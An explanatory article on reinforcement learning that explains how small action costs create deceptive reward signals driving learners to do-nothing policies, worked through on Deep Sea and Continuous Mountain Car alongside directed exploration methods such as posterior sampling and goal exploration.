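# Action costs in reinforcement learning: how penalties on acting hide useful actions from the learner

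## Rewards, action costs and ways of exploring

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns higher scores. Engineers use the method to train walking robots, game-playing programs and language models. In many of these applications, the score includes an action cost, which is a small penalty for every unit of force or every call to an outside tool. There is usually a good reason for the penalty, but if a penalised action leads to a reward only at the end of a long sequence, the agent is penalised many times before it receives any reward, and it may learn to do nothing at all.

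Suppose that starting an old petrol lawnmower takes five operations in the right order, each on one of four controls (fuel tap, choke, primer, pull cord). A mown lawn gives a reward of 10, and each operation carries a penalty of 0.1 for effort. Someone who knows the sequence gets a net reward of 9.5. Someone who has never seen the mower run and tries the controls at random finds the sequence about once in 1,024 attempts, so their average attempt earns a reward of about 0.01 and incurs a penalty of 0.5. After a morning of failed attempts, leaving the mower in the shed looks better to them than anything they have tried.

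### The learning loop

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard model. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a reward (a single number) together with the next state. The reward and next state can depend partly on chance. In the survey's example, an agent takes action 2 in state 65 and receives 7 units of reward. Later it takes action 2 in state 65 again, but receives 5 units and ends up in a different state. The agent sees the result of the action it took but isn't told which action would have been best in the long run, so it has to find out by trying actions.

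A policy gives the agent an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, or episode, often with a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that shrinks later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a recent overview, defines the remaining terms. The value V(s) of a state is the average return from that state onwards if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a does than the policy's average in that state. The advantages average to zero over the policy's own choices, so an action can have a positive advantage only if some other action does worse than it.

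Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate Q and pick the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy π depends on a set of adjustable numbers θ, usually the weights of a neural network, and each update moves θ a small step in the direction that raises the expected return J. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its teaching material on these methods, derives that direction:

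∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in θ that makes action a more probable in state s, and the advantage sets the size and sign of that change. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, works out whether the result of each action was better or worse than average, and makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less so. E is an average over episodes that the current policy produces, so a sequence of actions that never appears in the batch contributes nothing to the update. The agent's only learning signal is the difference in return between the behaviours it has sampled.

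### Charging for actions

A designer who wants to charge for acting subtracts the charge from the reward. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, use a form that fits most of the cases:

r(s, a) = R(s) − ρ · c(a)

Here R is the task reward, the part of the reward given for achieving the goal. The action cost c might be the square of the force a motor applies. The penalty weight ρ, zero or larger, scales the action cost. A do-nothing policy, which avoids all actions that have a cost, receives no task reward and no penalty, so its return is zero at every penalty weight.

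Designers penalize actions for several reasons. Motors draw current and wear out, and a jerky movement that does no harm in a simulator can break a real gearbox. Calls to a paid service cost money. The practice is also partly engineering custom. Kaelbling and colleagues describe quadratic penalties on states and actions as very common in adaptive control, an older and more mature field than reinforcement learning. Other penalties are meant for safety, and *RLVP* (2026) describes penalizing language-model agents for specific bad actions that a program can check for, such as running a destructive command.

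People use the word "penalty" for charges that work quite differently. An action cost falls on particular actions, or grows with force, and the agent can escape it by not acting. A uniform step cost takes the same amount at every time step whatever the agent does. The usual example, which Murphy gives, is the shortest-path problem, where the reward is −1 at each step until the agent reaches the goal. Waiting then costs as much as moving, and the only way to stop the charge is to finish. (If every episode lasts equally long, a uniform step cost takes the same total from every policy and leaves their ranking alone.)

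*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) recommends this uniform charge, which it confusingly calls an "action penalty". It cites an argument that, when an agent's Q estimates all start at zero and the only reward is 1 at the goal, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a charge at every step, a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states is enough. The charge pushes the estimate for each action the agent tries below zero, so untried actions look better and the agent tries those next. With an action cost, waiting is free, so its estimate stays at zero while the estimates for the charged actions drop below zero, and the agent settles on waiting.

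A uniform penalty on every step can help exploration considerably in Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) reports that with a reward of −1 per step, exploration was no longer the bottleneck, even in a widened valley. Restarting the car at random moments, which is meant to speed up the search, made little difference in this setting and did slight harm at the highest restart rates.

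A designer can set a hard limit on total action cost instead of subtracting the cost from the reward. The goal is then to find the policy that earns the highest task reward within that limit, say ten tool calls per task. Actions within the limit carry no penalty, so an agent that already meets it gains nothing by acting less.

### The best policy and the policy that learning reaches

If the penalty for using the mower rises from 0.1 to 3 per operation, the best policy is to leave the mower alone, because the five operations now cost 15 and the lawn is still worth 10. (The break-even point is 2 per operation.) An agent that learns to do nothing has then learned the right policy for its reward, and the fault lies with whoever set the penalty weight. An experiment in *RLVP* is an extreme case. When training kept the penalty but dropped the reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in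 every run, as expected with nothing to gain by acting. At 0.1 per operation, starting the mower is still the best policy by a wide margin, and the penalty only makes it harder to find. This case needs explaining because the reward function is, in a sense, right.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 about which changes to a reward leave the best policies unchanged. If Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, then adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ never changes which policies are best, because it shifts every policy's return from a given starting state by the same constant. Without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added term has this guarantee. An action cost does not generally have this form, since two actions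 that lead to the same state can carry different penalties. The designer therefore has to compare magnitudes, as with the mower. The guarantee also doesn't cover learning speed. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a badly chosen Φ can slow learning arbitrarily without changing the best policy.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested an action cost that looks harmless. Their agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, and success earns a reward of 1. Five kinds of neural network with memory succeeded in 14 to 20 per cent of evaluation episodes, and one without memory in 6 per cent. The researchers then subtracted 1/128 from the reward for each step off the path, in episodes of at most 128 steps,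 which they say leaves the best policy unchanged. All six networks, already weak without the penalty, fell to a success rate of zero over ten runs each. The task was still learnable with an exploration bonus, an extra reward that the learner itself produces for reaching new or uncertain situations. With this bonus, the five networks with memory succeeded in between 13 and 59 per cent of episodes under the same penalty.

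### Exploring with and without direction

Whether the agent ever finds the good sequence depends on how it explores. Most widely used algorithms rely on undirected exploration, which adds randomness to the choice of action without regard to what the agent does not yet know. *MAXINFORL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) describes the common forms. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it takes one at random. For continuous actions, such as torques, the agent adds Gaussian noise to the action. Boltzmann sampling gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where a higher temperature τ makes the choices more even. An entropy bonus adds a term to the objective that grows as the policy becomes more random, which keeps the policy from settling on one action too early.

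Exploration methods differ in how they treat an action that looks bad. Murphy compares ε-greedy and Boltzmann sampling on a choice between two actions. With ε at 0.1, ε-greedy picks the worse-looking action 5 per cent of the time, whether the estimated values are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. Boltzmann sampling at temperature 1 picks it 45 per cent of the time in the closer case and almost never in the other. This makes Boltzmann sampling a problem under an action cost, because the agent tries the penalised actions less and less as their estimates fall. Neither method distinguishes an action the agent has tried a thousand times from one it has never tried.

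Random choices also rarely produce a particular long sequence of actions. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) analyses a grid in which the agent has 13 steps, just enough to reach the goal without detours. If only the goal gives a reward, the number of samples that ε-greedy needs grows as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of steps. With four possible moves, that is 4¹³, or about 67 million. Small rewards along the way can remove most of the difficulty, but if they are placed where they distract the agent from the goal, the number of samples needed again grows exponentially.

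An action cost makes exploring with random noise even harder because it penalizes the noise itself. A motor that jitters around zero uses energy at every step without making progress, so the easiest way to improve the return is to jitter less. An entropy bonus rewards randomness, so the net effect depends on the relative weights of the bonus and the action cost.

Directed exploration means choosing actions because their outcome is uncertain or new to the agent. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) traces the distinction between directed and undirected exploration to work by Thrun in 1992. The uncertainty here is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of data and, unlike the randomness of a dice throw, shrinks as the agent gathers more. One way to use it is optimism, where the agent acts as if the best outcome still compatible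 with the data were true. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the effort of directed exploration can grow polynomially with the number of states, while that of undirected exploration generally grows exponentially. However, according to the same text, directed methods are not easy to apply when the state has many dimensions, as it does for a robot with a camera.

### Flat and deceptive signals

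If operating the mower costs nothing, random guessing earns 0.01 on average and doing nothing earns 0. About nine times in ten, a batch of 100 attempts contains no success, and every return in it is 0. The signal from such a batch is flat because the actions tried look equally good, so the agent learns nothing about which is useful. In the policy-gradient formula, all the advantages are zero, so the update is zero too.

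*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) quantifies this for a chain of states with four actions in each and a reward only at the far end. If the policy gives the right action a probability below one quarter in every state, the gradient is no larger than (1/3) to the power H/4, where H is the length of the chain. For H = 1,000 that is less than 10⁻¹¹⁹, although the policy's return is at least 125 units below that of the best policy. The gradient is this small because the agent almost never reaches the reward, even though a vanishing gradient would normally suggest that learning is complete. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) proves, under its own assumptions, that the gradient vanishes in sparse-reward settings more generally. This difficulty is specific to methods that follow the gradient. Directed exploration algorithms for small, enumerable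 environments solve the same chain in a polynomial number of steps.

When the penalty of 0.1 is restored, the returns in a batch without a success are no longer all equal, and the highest come from the attempts that the person gave up soonest. Those attempts have a positive advantage, so the update makes touching the mower less likely, and success becomes even rarer. This signal is deceptive, meaning that it points away from the best policy.

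The process ends at the do-nothing policy, which is a local optimum because every small change makes it worse, although a very different policy is better. Suppose a person already knows the right controls but hesitates to use them, so that at each of five steps they perform the right operation with probability x and otherwise wait. Their average return is 10x⁵ − 0.5x. It falls as x rises from zero to about 0.32, then increases, and becomes positive only when x passes 0.47. A learner that starts below 0.32 and follows the gradient will stop using the mower altogether.

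Penalties on acting can easily mislead a learner, but other reward schemes can too. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes how a reward for getting closer to a machine can lead a robot into a dead end. For penalties, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, imagine a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors and is also told to limit damage to itself. Early on, exploring is much more likely to damage the robot than to find a survivor, so this sensible-sounding instruction may teach it not to explore.

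Ecoffet and colleagues also report a real case, the Atari game Pitfall. It has only 32 positive rewards scattered over 255 rooms, and many actions lead to small losses. Standard algorithms learned to stand still or to move back and forth near the start. Their method keeps an archive of promising situations and returns to them before exploring further. With some hand-coded knowledge of the game, it reached a mean score of almost 60,000.

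## Deep Sea: the effect of a small cost worked out exactly

Deep Sea is a standard test problem with the same structure as the lawnmower example, and it is simple enough to work through on paper. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses it to distinguish algorithms that explore well from those that do not. The action costs add up to at most 1 per cent of the reward.

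The environment is an N × N grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right, so every episode lasts N steps. A chest lies in the bottom right corner, and the agent opens it only by moving right at every step, along the diagonal. Each move right from a cell on the diagonal carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moves left carry none. If the chest holds treasure, opening it gives a reward of 1, so the best policy earns 0.99. The do-nothing policy moves left at every step and earns 0.

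At the start, the agent doesn't know which of its two buttons means "right". The assignment varies at random from cell to cell, so the agent has to learn it separately in each one. It also doesn't know whether the chest holds treasure or a bomb, which gives a reward of −1, and it considers the two equally likely.

### Which way the slope points

The following calculation is this reference's own, and it assumes that the chest holds treasure. Suppose the policy moves right with the same probability p in every cell. The agent pays the k-th charge only if it has moved right k times in a row, which has probability p^k, and it reaches the treasure with probability p^N. Its expected return is therefore

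J(p) = p^N − (0.01/N) · (p + p² + … + p^N)

A policy-gradient learner follows the slope:

dJ/dp = N·p^(N−1) − (0.01/N) · (1 + 2p + 3p² + … + N·p^(N−1))

The first term is the pull towards the treasure and the second is the pull of the cost. A learner with no information about the grid starts at p = 1/2, where the first term is N/2^(N−1) and falls by nearly half with each extra row. The sum in the second bracket is close to 4 for all but the smallest grids, so the second term is about 0.04/N and shrinks much more slowly.

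| N | Pull towards the treasure | Pull of the cost | Slope favours | Chance of any success in 1,000 random episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0195 | 0.0040 | right | 62% |
| 13 | 0.0032 | 0.0031 | right | 11% |
| 14 | 0.0017 | 0.0029 | left | 6% |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.0020 | left | 0.1% |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0008 | left | about 1 in 10¹² |

At N = 10, the treasure's effect on the learner is about five times as large as the cost's, but at N = 20 the cost's effect is about fifty times as large as the treasure's. The best policy is the same on both grids and earns 0.99 on each, even though the net effect changes sign between N = 13 and N = 14.

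With a cost ten times larger, the flip comes only five rows earlier, between N = 8 and N = 9, where the best policy still earns 0.9. Reducing the cost helps just as little, since halving the penalty weight to correct a passive agent gains only about one row. The effects of the cost and the treasure on the slope cancel when the total charge for the full journey is about N²/2^(N+1). For the slope to favour the treasure, that total would have to be below 0.02 per cent of the treasure at N = 20, and below roughly one part in a trillion at N = 50.

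At p = 0 the slope of the return is −0.01/N on any grid with more than one row, so doing nothing is a local optimum even on the small grids where learning goes well. As with the lawnmower, the return rises only once p passes a turning point, which is about 0.40 for N = 10, 0.64 for N = 20 and 0.84 for N = 50. A learner that starts at p = 1/2 is above the turning point on the smallest of these grids but below it on the other two. Starting with a bias towards moving right would fix this, but the designer would need to know which action moves right in each cell.

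Using a single probability for the whole grid is a simplification, which *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also makes in its analysis of a chain of decisions. An agent that faces scrambled buttons has a separate probability for each cell. If all of these start at 1/2 and N is 20, the slope favours left in the first ten cells of the diagonal and right in the last ten, where the agent has already incurred most of the penalties. The slope in the deeper cells helps little, because an agent that learns to turn left near the top stops visiting them. With separate probabilities, the problem also appears at a smaller N, since the slope in the first cell favours left from N = 10 onwards.

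A widely used version of the problem, from *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), is slightly harsher because it charges 0.01/N for every move right, whether or not the agent is on the diagonal. If the agent moves right with the same probability p in every state, the cost lowers the gradient of expected return with respect to p by exactly 0.01 at every grid size. The gradient at p = 1/2 then changes from positive to negative between N = 11 and N = 12. Osband, Doron and colleagues explain that following the small rewards along the way leads the agent away from the best policy.

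### What the learner sees in a batch

So far the learner has had the exact slope, which would take infinitely many episodes to measure. A real learner estimates the slope from a batch of episodes. At N = 20, a random episode succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, so only about one in a thousand batches of 1,000 episodes contains a success. In all the other batches, the estimated slope reflects only the action cost, and it is misleading in the same way as in the lawnmower example.

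The estimate is still correct on average. In the rare batch with a success, the policy-gradient formula gives a pull towards the treasure of about 0.04, twenty times the pull of the cost. Averaged over a thousand batches, this is the 0.00004 in the table. But the learner changes its policy before it has seen a thousand batches. Once p has dropped from 0.50 to 0.45, successes are eight times rarer.

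Sampling also misleads the learner on some grids where the exact slope favours the treasure. At N = 13 the slope still barely favours it, but nearly nine batches in ten contain no success, and each of those batches gives the learner evidence only for moving left.

Larger batches would fix the sampling problem but would not change the gradient. Even without an action cost, an exact gradient can be too small to learn from quickly, as on the chain described earlier with a reward only at the far end. *MADE* (2021) tested policy-gradient methods with exact gradients on such a chain, and they reached the best policy quickly when the objective included an extra term that favours spreading visits over all states and actions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs another environment in which following the gradient takes exponentially long. Learning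 is very slow in these examples without the extra term, but in a large Deep Sea grid the action cost moves the learner away from the best policy.

### Why random actions need 2^N episodes

An agent that picks its buttons at random opens the chest with probability (1/2)^N, so it needs 2^N episodes on average to do it once. That is about a million episodes for N = 20 and about 10¹⁵ for N = 50, where the grid has only 2,500 cells.

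Undirected exploration is less likely to find the treasure once the agent has learned from the penalty than when it acts purely at random. In any cell where an ε-greedy agent has received the penalty for moving right but has not found the treasure, "left" has the higher estimated value, and with ε at 0.1 the agent moves right only one time in twenty. If the agent had learned this preference along the whole diagonal of a 20-row grid, it would reach the treasure about once in 10²⁶ episodes.

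Osband and colleagues also consider two agents that add no noise. The first always follows the policy that looks best on current evidence. Treasure and bomb are equally likely, so the unopened chest is worth nothing on average, and because moving right carries a penalty, this agent never goes to the chest. The second agent also values information, but only what its next action will reveal. It tries the buttons in the first cell until it knows which one means "right". Pressing that button again would teach it nothing immediately and incur a penalty of 0.01/N, so it moves left from then on. Without the penalty, both agents would be indifferent between left and right and might sometimes move towards the chest.

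### Exploring several steps ahead

The second agent lacks deep exploration. An agent explores deeply if it values an action for where it leads, including to places where it can learn something later, and will accept a run of losses to get there. One way to achieve this is optimism, which here means assuming that the chest holds treasure until the agent has looked. An optimistic agent moves right wherever it knows which button does so, and tries a button wherever it doesn't know. In each episode it learns the correct button for at least one more cell of the diagonal, so it knows the whole diagonal within N episodes.

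Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling after a 1933 paper by William Thompson, replaces the optimistic assumption with a random draw. The agent keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over possible environments given the data so far. Before each episode it draws one possibility from this distribution, acts as if it were true for the whole episode, and then updates the distribution. Until the agent has opened the chest, half of its draws have treasure in the chest, and in those episodes it acts like the optimistic agent. It is therefore expected to learn the best policy within about 2N episodes. For N = 50 that is about 100 episodes, compared with 10¹⁵ for random actions.

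The agent must keep the same draw for the whole episode. If it drew afresh at each step, then even if it already knew what every button did, it would need to draw "treasure" N times in a row to reach the chest, which again has probability (1/2)^N. When it draws once per episode, a single draw of "treasure" is enough to get it all the way down. According to Osband and colleagues, a 1998 method that also sampled value functions failed to explore deeply because it drew a new one at every time step.

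Random draws have no advantage over optimism in Deep Sea, and the case for them comes from other problems. In *On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Osband and Van Roy (2017) describe a choice between a sure reward of 1 and a path whose total value is uncertain, with a standard deviation of ε spread evenly over τ steps. Whether the path is worth trying should depend only on ε. Common optimistic algorithms add up the uncertainties step by step, which inflates the total to ε√τ, so they may explore a long path and ignore a short one that is equally uncertain. An agent that samples takes the uncertain path with a probability equal to its chance of being the better choice, whatever its length. Optimistic methods could in principle combine the uncertainties correctly, but the computation may be intractable.

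Optimism is also hard to maintain in a neural network. In a table, the designer can set every estimate high at the start, and each one stays high until the agent tries that action. *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) shows that a network's estimates for untried actions can drop after a little training on other data. Rashid, Peng and colleagues therefore keep the optimism outside the network, as a bonus that shrinks each time the agent tries the action.

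### Drawing a value function

Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for most problems, so Osband and colleagues approximate a draw from it with randomised value functions. Their algorithm, randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), adds random noise to the rewards in all the recorded experience and fits the estimates Q(s, a) to the altered data. The agent then follows the resulting Q for one episode.

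In the simplest version, with one table entry per state and action, each new estimate is an average over the n records of that state and action:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + max Q(s′, a′) + z ]

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the state that followed, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and z is the added noise, with variance v. Averaging over n records reduces the variance of the noise to v/n, which is v for an action with one record and v/10,000 for an action with 10,000. The estimates of rarely tried actions therefore vary widely between draws, and in some episodes they are high enough for the agent to try those actions.

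The noise also affects the estimates for earlier states, because each estimate contains the estimate for the following state. Uncertainty about a cell deep in the grid therefore makes the estimates vary in the cells above it as well, so uncertainty about the last row can give the agent a reason to move right in the first. For this to work, the algorithm has to keep the same noise throughout one calculation. If it drew new noise for every row, high and low values would tend to cancel as the calculation moved up the grid.

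Refitting everything before each episode takes more and more computation as the data grow. For larger problems, Osband and colleagues train a set of neural networks, each on its own altered version of the data, and pick one at random at the start of each episode. They also add the output of a second, fixed network with random weights to each network's output, which helps keep the networks from all settling on an estimate of zero. On a grid with N = 25, the benefit of adding networks levelled off at about 20 networks.

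### How learning time grows with the grid

Osband and colleagues define learning time as the number of episodes until the average shortfall from the best policy, over all episodes so far, is 0.5 or less. With a linear value function whose features can represent the correct values, learning time grew roughly as N². Their ensemble of 20 neural networks also avoided exponential growth in learning time on grids of up to 50 rows. In the 2019 benchmark, which allows 10,000 episodes, two standard algorithms without deep exploration (DQN, which learns values, and A2C, which combines a policy gradient with learned values) failed as the grid grew. Only Bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble method in the same family as RLSVI, scaled well up to N = 50.

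*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes an algorithm that needs only one network. Before each episode, the algorithm trains the network on a randomly weighted mixture of real experience and invented transitions, then keeps it fixed during the episode. With N = 20, it settled on the best policy after about 600 episodes, against 5,210 for an ensemble of 20 networks. It solved N = 50 in about 1,925 episodes, and its learning time grew as N^1.45, compared with N³ for the ensemble.

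The invented transitions have random rewards between 0 and 1, so they make unvisited cells look promising. When Vashishtha removed them and kept only the random weighting of real data, the algorithm did not find the treasure in any of ten runs of 10,000 episodes, and neither did DQN. Reweighting cannot help if every recorded reward is negative or zero. Randomised value functions therefore depend on some prior belief that untried actions might be good. Several other approximations lose this uncertainty where data are missing, which is one reason approximate Thompson sampling with neural networks can fail.

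The evidence on exact posterior sampling is mixed. It had the lowest losses of the three algorithms that Osband and colleagues compared on a ten-row grid. Ma and Lee (*EUBRL*, 2025) found that it scaled worse than most of its rivals, probably because it keeps drawing new possibilities when it has nearly finished learning. Their test was stricter because an algorithm had to match the best policy exactly over consecutive episodes. In *Delightful Exploration* (2026), a new method equalled or beat posterior sampling at every grid size tested.

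### What a toy problem cannot show

These experiments all use a total action cost of 0.01 and do not compare it with a cost of zero. Random exploration needs 2^N episodes with or without the cost, so DQN's failure on a large grid does not show how much the cost hurts learning. The slope calculation separates the effect of the cost from the difficulty of exploration, but only for a simplified policy-gradient learner.

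Deep Sea is also an extreme case. Only one sequence of actions succeeds, whereas a robot can usually reach its goal in many slightly different ways, which makes a lucky success more likely. The standard grid also has no randomness, so one visit to the chest is enough to learn what it contains. Ma and Lee tested a noisy version, in which moves towards the treasure sometimes go wrong and the rewards in both bottom corners vary at random, and found it harder.

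The scrambled buttons also add to Deep Sea's difficulty. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) reports that if the correct action is the same in every state of a similar chain, a neural network generalises from the first few states and suddenly solves the whole chain. Osband and colleagues note that when one button always means "right" in Deep Sea, a network can start with the best policy by chance, because of its random initial weights. Real tasks often have such regularities, so 2^N can be far too high an estimate for them.

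The cost in Deep Sea is unrealistically small as well. Ma and Lee designed LazyChain, a chain with a larger cost. The agent starts in the middle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step along the chain, but no cost for staying where it is. The reward at the left end barely covers the cost of getting there, while the reward at the right end clearly exceeds it. An agent that has explored too little can settle for the left end or never move. Their algorithm, which gives more weight to uncertainty and less to estimated reward wherever it has little data, solved LazyChain more reliably than the other algorithms they tried, including when each move had a one-in-five chance of being reversed.

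Osband and colleagues also tested a task without a grid, in which a cart has to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. Every hundredth of a second, the agent pushes left, pushes right or does nothing. Each push subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and each time step with the pole upright and steady near the middle of the track adds 1. Pushing throughout a ten-second episode would subtract 10 in total, while balancing the pole for half of it would add 500. DQN with ε-greedy exploration nevertheless learned to keep the cart motionless, however slowly the researchers reduced ε. An ensemble of 20 networks of the same design learned to swing the pole up. The same exploration method failed with a linear value function or a network with a single layer, so success required both good exploration and a model that could represent the solution.

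## Continuous Mountain Car: learning from the energy charge before the goal is found

In Deep Sea, random actions almost never find the treasure, so it is hard to tell how much harm the action cost does. The harm is easier to judge in Continuous Mountain Car, a standard test for algorithms that choose how hard to push, because some kinds of random behaviour reach the goal within a few episodes. Widely used algorithms still often fail, and the main suspected cause is that they start learning from the energy charge before they have ever received the reward.

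The task goes back to Andrew Moore's PhD thesis of 1990. A car starts at rest near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the documentation of the standard version, gives the equations. At each step the agent chooses a force a between −1 (full throttle to the left) and 1 (full throttle to the right). The velocity v and the position x then change:

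v′ = v + 0.0015 · a − 0.0025 · cos(3x)

x′ = x + v′

The cosine term is gravity, which pulls with 0.0025 on the steepest part of the slope, while the engine can push with only 0.0015. From rest at the lowest point, near x = −0.52, full throttle to the right carries the car to about x = −0.05, less than half the height of the flag at x = 0.45, and then it rolls back. To get higher, the car has to rock back and forth, gaining speed on each swing.

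Each step subtracts 0.1 · a² from the reward. Reaching the flag adds 100 and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 999 steps. The best policies score a little higher than driving at full throttle. In *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025), an agent trained with TD3, a common algorithm for continuous actions, averaged 93.5 over 1,000 episodes, so its energy penalty averaged about 6.5.

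| Behaviour in one episode | Energy charge | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Full throttle throughout, flag not reached | 99.9 | −99.9 |
| Uniformly random forces, flag not reached | 33.3 | −33.3 |
| No force at all | 0 | 0 |
| Full throttle, flag reached after 100 steps | 10 | 90 |
| Trained TD3 agent, average | 6.5 | 93.5 |

The random forces incur a third of the maximum energy charge on average, because a² averages one third when a is uniform between −1 and 1.

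The energy charge is small for an agent that already knows how to reach the flag. An agent that is still searching loses much more reward, because its failed episodes run to the full 999 steps. If it always uses full throttle and its successes take 100 steps, it must reach the flag in more than half of its episodes to do better than resting. With uniformly random forces, it must succeed in roughly one episode in four.

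### Why the reward is deceptive

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, call this reward deceptive. Until the agent reaches the flag, every return is zero or negative, and the highest returns come from applying the least force. Updates based on these returns therefore reduce the force. Learning succeeds only if the agent reaches the flag early enough for the reward of 100 to outweigh its growing tendency to stop accelerating. *Provably Correct Optimization and Exploration with Non-linear Policies* (2021) describes doing nothing as a locally optimal policy for this task.

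An agent that has already learned to reach the flag faces a second hazard. It can still raise its return by using less force, until slightly less force is too little to reach the flag and the return drops by about 100. Colas and colleagues borrow the term "gradient cliff" for this drop.

One experiment measured how quickly different methods first reach the flag, with 1,000 trials per method. The learner was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains two neural networks. The critic estimates Q(s, a) from stored experience. The actor outputs a single action, and training shifts that action towards ones the critic scores higher. The actor is deterministic, so DDPG explores by adding noise to either the action or the actor's weights. Within 50,000 steps, or about 50 full-length episodes, DDPG reached the flag in 22 per cent of trials with noise on the actions and in 42 per cent with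 noise on the weights.

The rival method, a goal exploration process, ignores the reward while it explores. It begins with five episodes, each using a policy with random parameters. After every episode it records the range of positions the car covered, the furthest position it reached and the energy it spent. It then draws random targets for these three quantities, looks up the recorded policy that came closest to each target, and tries a slightly altered copy. This method reached the flag in every trial, after an average of 3,875 steps with a simple two-parameter policy and 3,773 with a neural network the same size as DDPG's.

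An average of about 3,800 steps is less than the five random episodes can take, and Colas and colleagues confirm that the method already reached the flag in this opening phase, before it had chosen any targets. The furthest position would have been a strong hint, but the method did not need it because essentially random policies were enough. They conclude that the task is simple for an algorithm that the reward does not mislead. DDPG does worse because it learns from the penalty before it finds the goal.

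The comparison does not isolate the penalty completely, since a randomly drawn policy moves the car differently from noise added to a learned one. A cleaner test would run the same DDPG with and without the charge. There is also evidence that early learning can stop exploration when acting is free. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, used the same car without an energy charge and with a reward that stays constant everywhere except near the flag. One of their agents learned a model of the car and planned only for reward. It reached the flag in the first episode with five of ten random seeds, while its model was still close to random, and with none after the second episode. Once the model was accurate, every plan the agent could simulate looked equally good, so it stayed near the start. (The same agent with an added term for information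 reached the flag in its first episode with all ten seeds.)

Learning can therefore fail before the first success even when the reward is flat, and the energy charge makes this problem worse by making the reward misleading.

### Exploring first and learning afterwards

If learning too early causes the problem, the agent can postpone it. In GEP-PG, a method from Colas and colleagues, goal exploration first collects a varied set of episodes without regard to reward. DDPG then learns from these stored episodes, including the successful ones, and continues training from there.

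On Mountain Car, GEP-PG worked slightly better than DDPG alone but not as well as goal exploration alone. Goal exploration stores every policy it has tried and can always return to the best one, whereas DDPG can find a good policy and then lose it. GEP-PG did best on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors and a similar charge on force. With noise on the network weights, it reached a final score of 5,740, compared with 4,961 for DDPG and 2,105 for goal exploration alone. Exploring without the reward is good for finding a first solution, and following the gradient is better for refining it when the body is more complicated.

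*Provably Correct Optimization and Exploration with Non-linear Policies* removes the charge from exploration in a different way. While exploring, its agent receives the larger of the reward and a bonus for unfamiliar situations, rather than their sum. Before the car reaches the flag, the reward is never above zero, so a positive bonus replaces it and the energy charge disappears. If the two were added, the charge would still favor gentle driving, and the designer would have to make the bonus large enough to outweigh it.

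### How the penalty falls on noise

The usual policy for continuous actions is Gaussian. It has a mean force μ and adds noise of standard deviation σ, so that a = μ + σε, where ε is a standard normal random number. The penalty depends on the average of a²:

E[a²] = E[μ² + 2μσε + σ²ε²] = μ² + σ²

The middle term disappears because ε averages zero, and ε² averages one. The expected charge per step is therefore 0.1μ² + 0.1σ², and the second part is a charge on exploration. An agent with a mean force of zero and σ = 0.5 loses about 25 reward per episode to its noise. Reducing σ to 0.45 cuts that loss by nearly 5. Reaching the flag is worth 100, so the reduction raises the expected return unless it lowers the chance of success by about five percentage points or more. When the noise almost never reaches the flag, reducing σ can't lower the chance of success by that much, so σ keeps shrinking.

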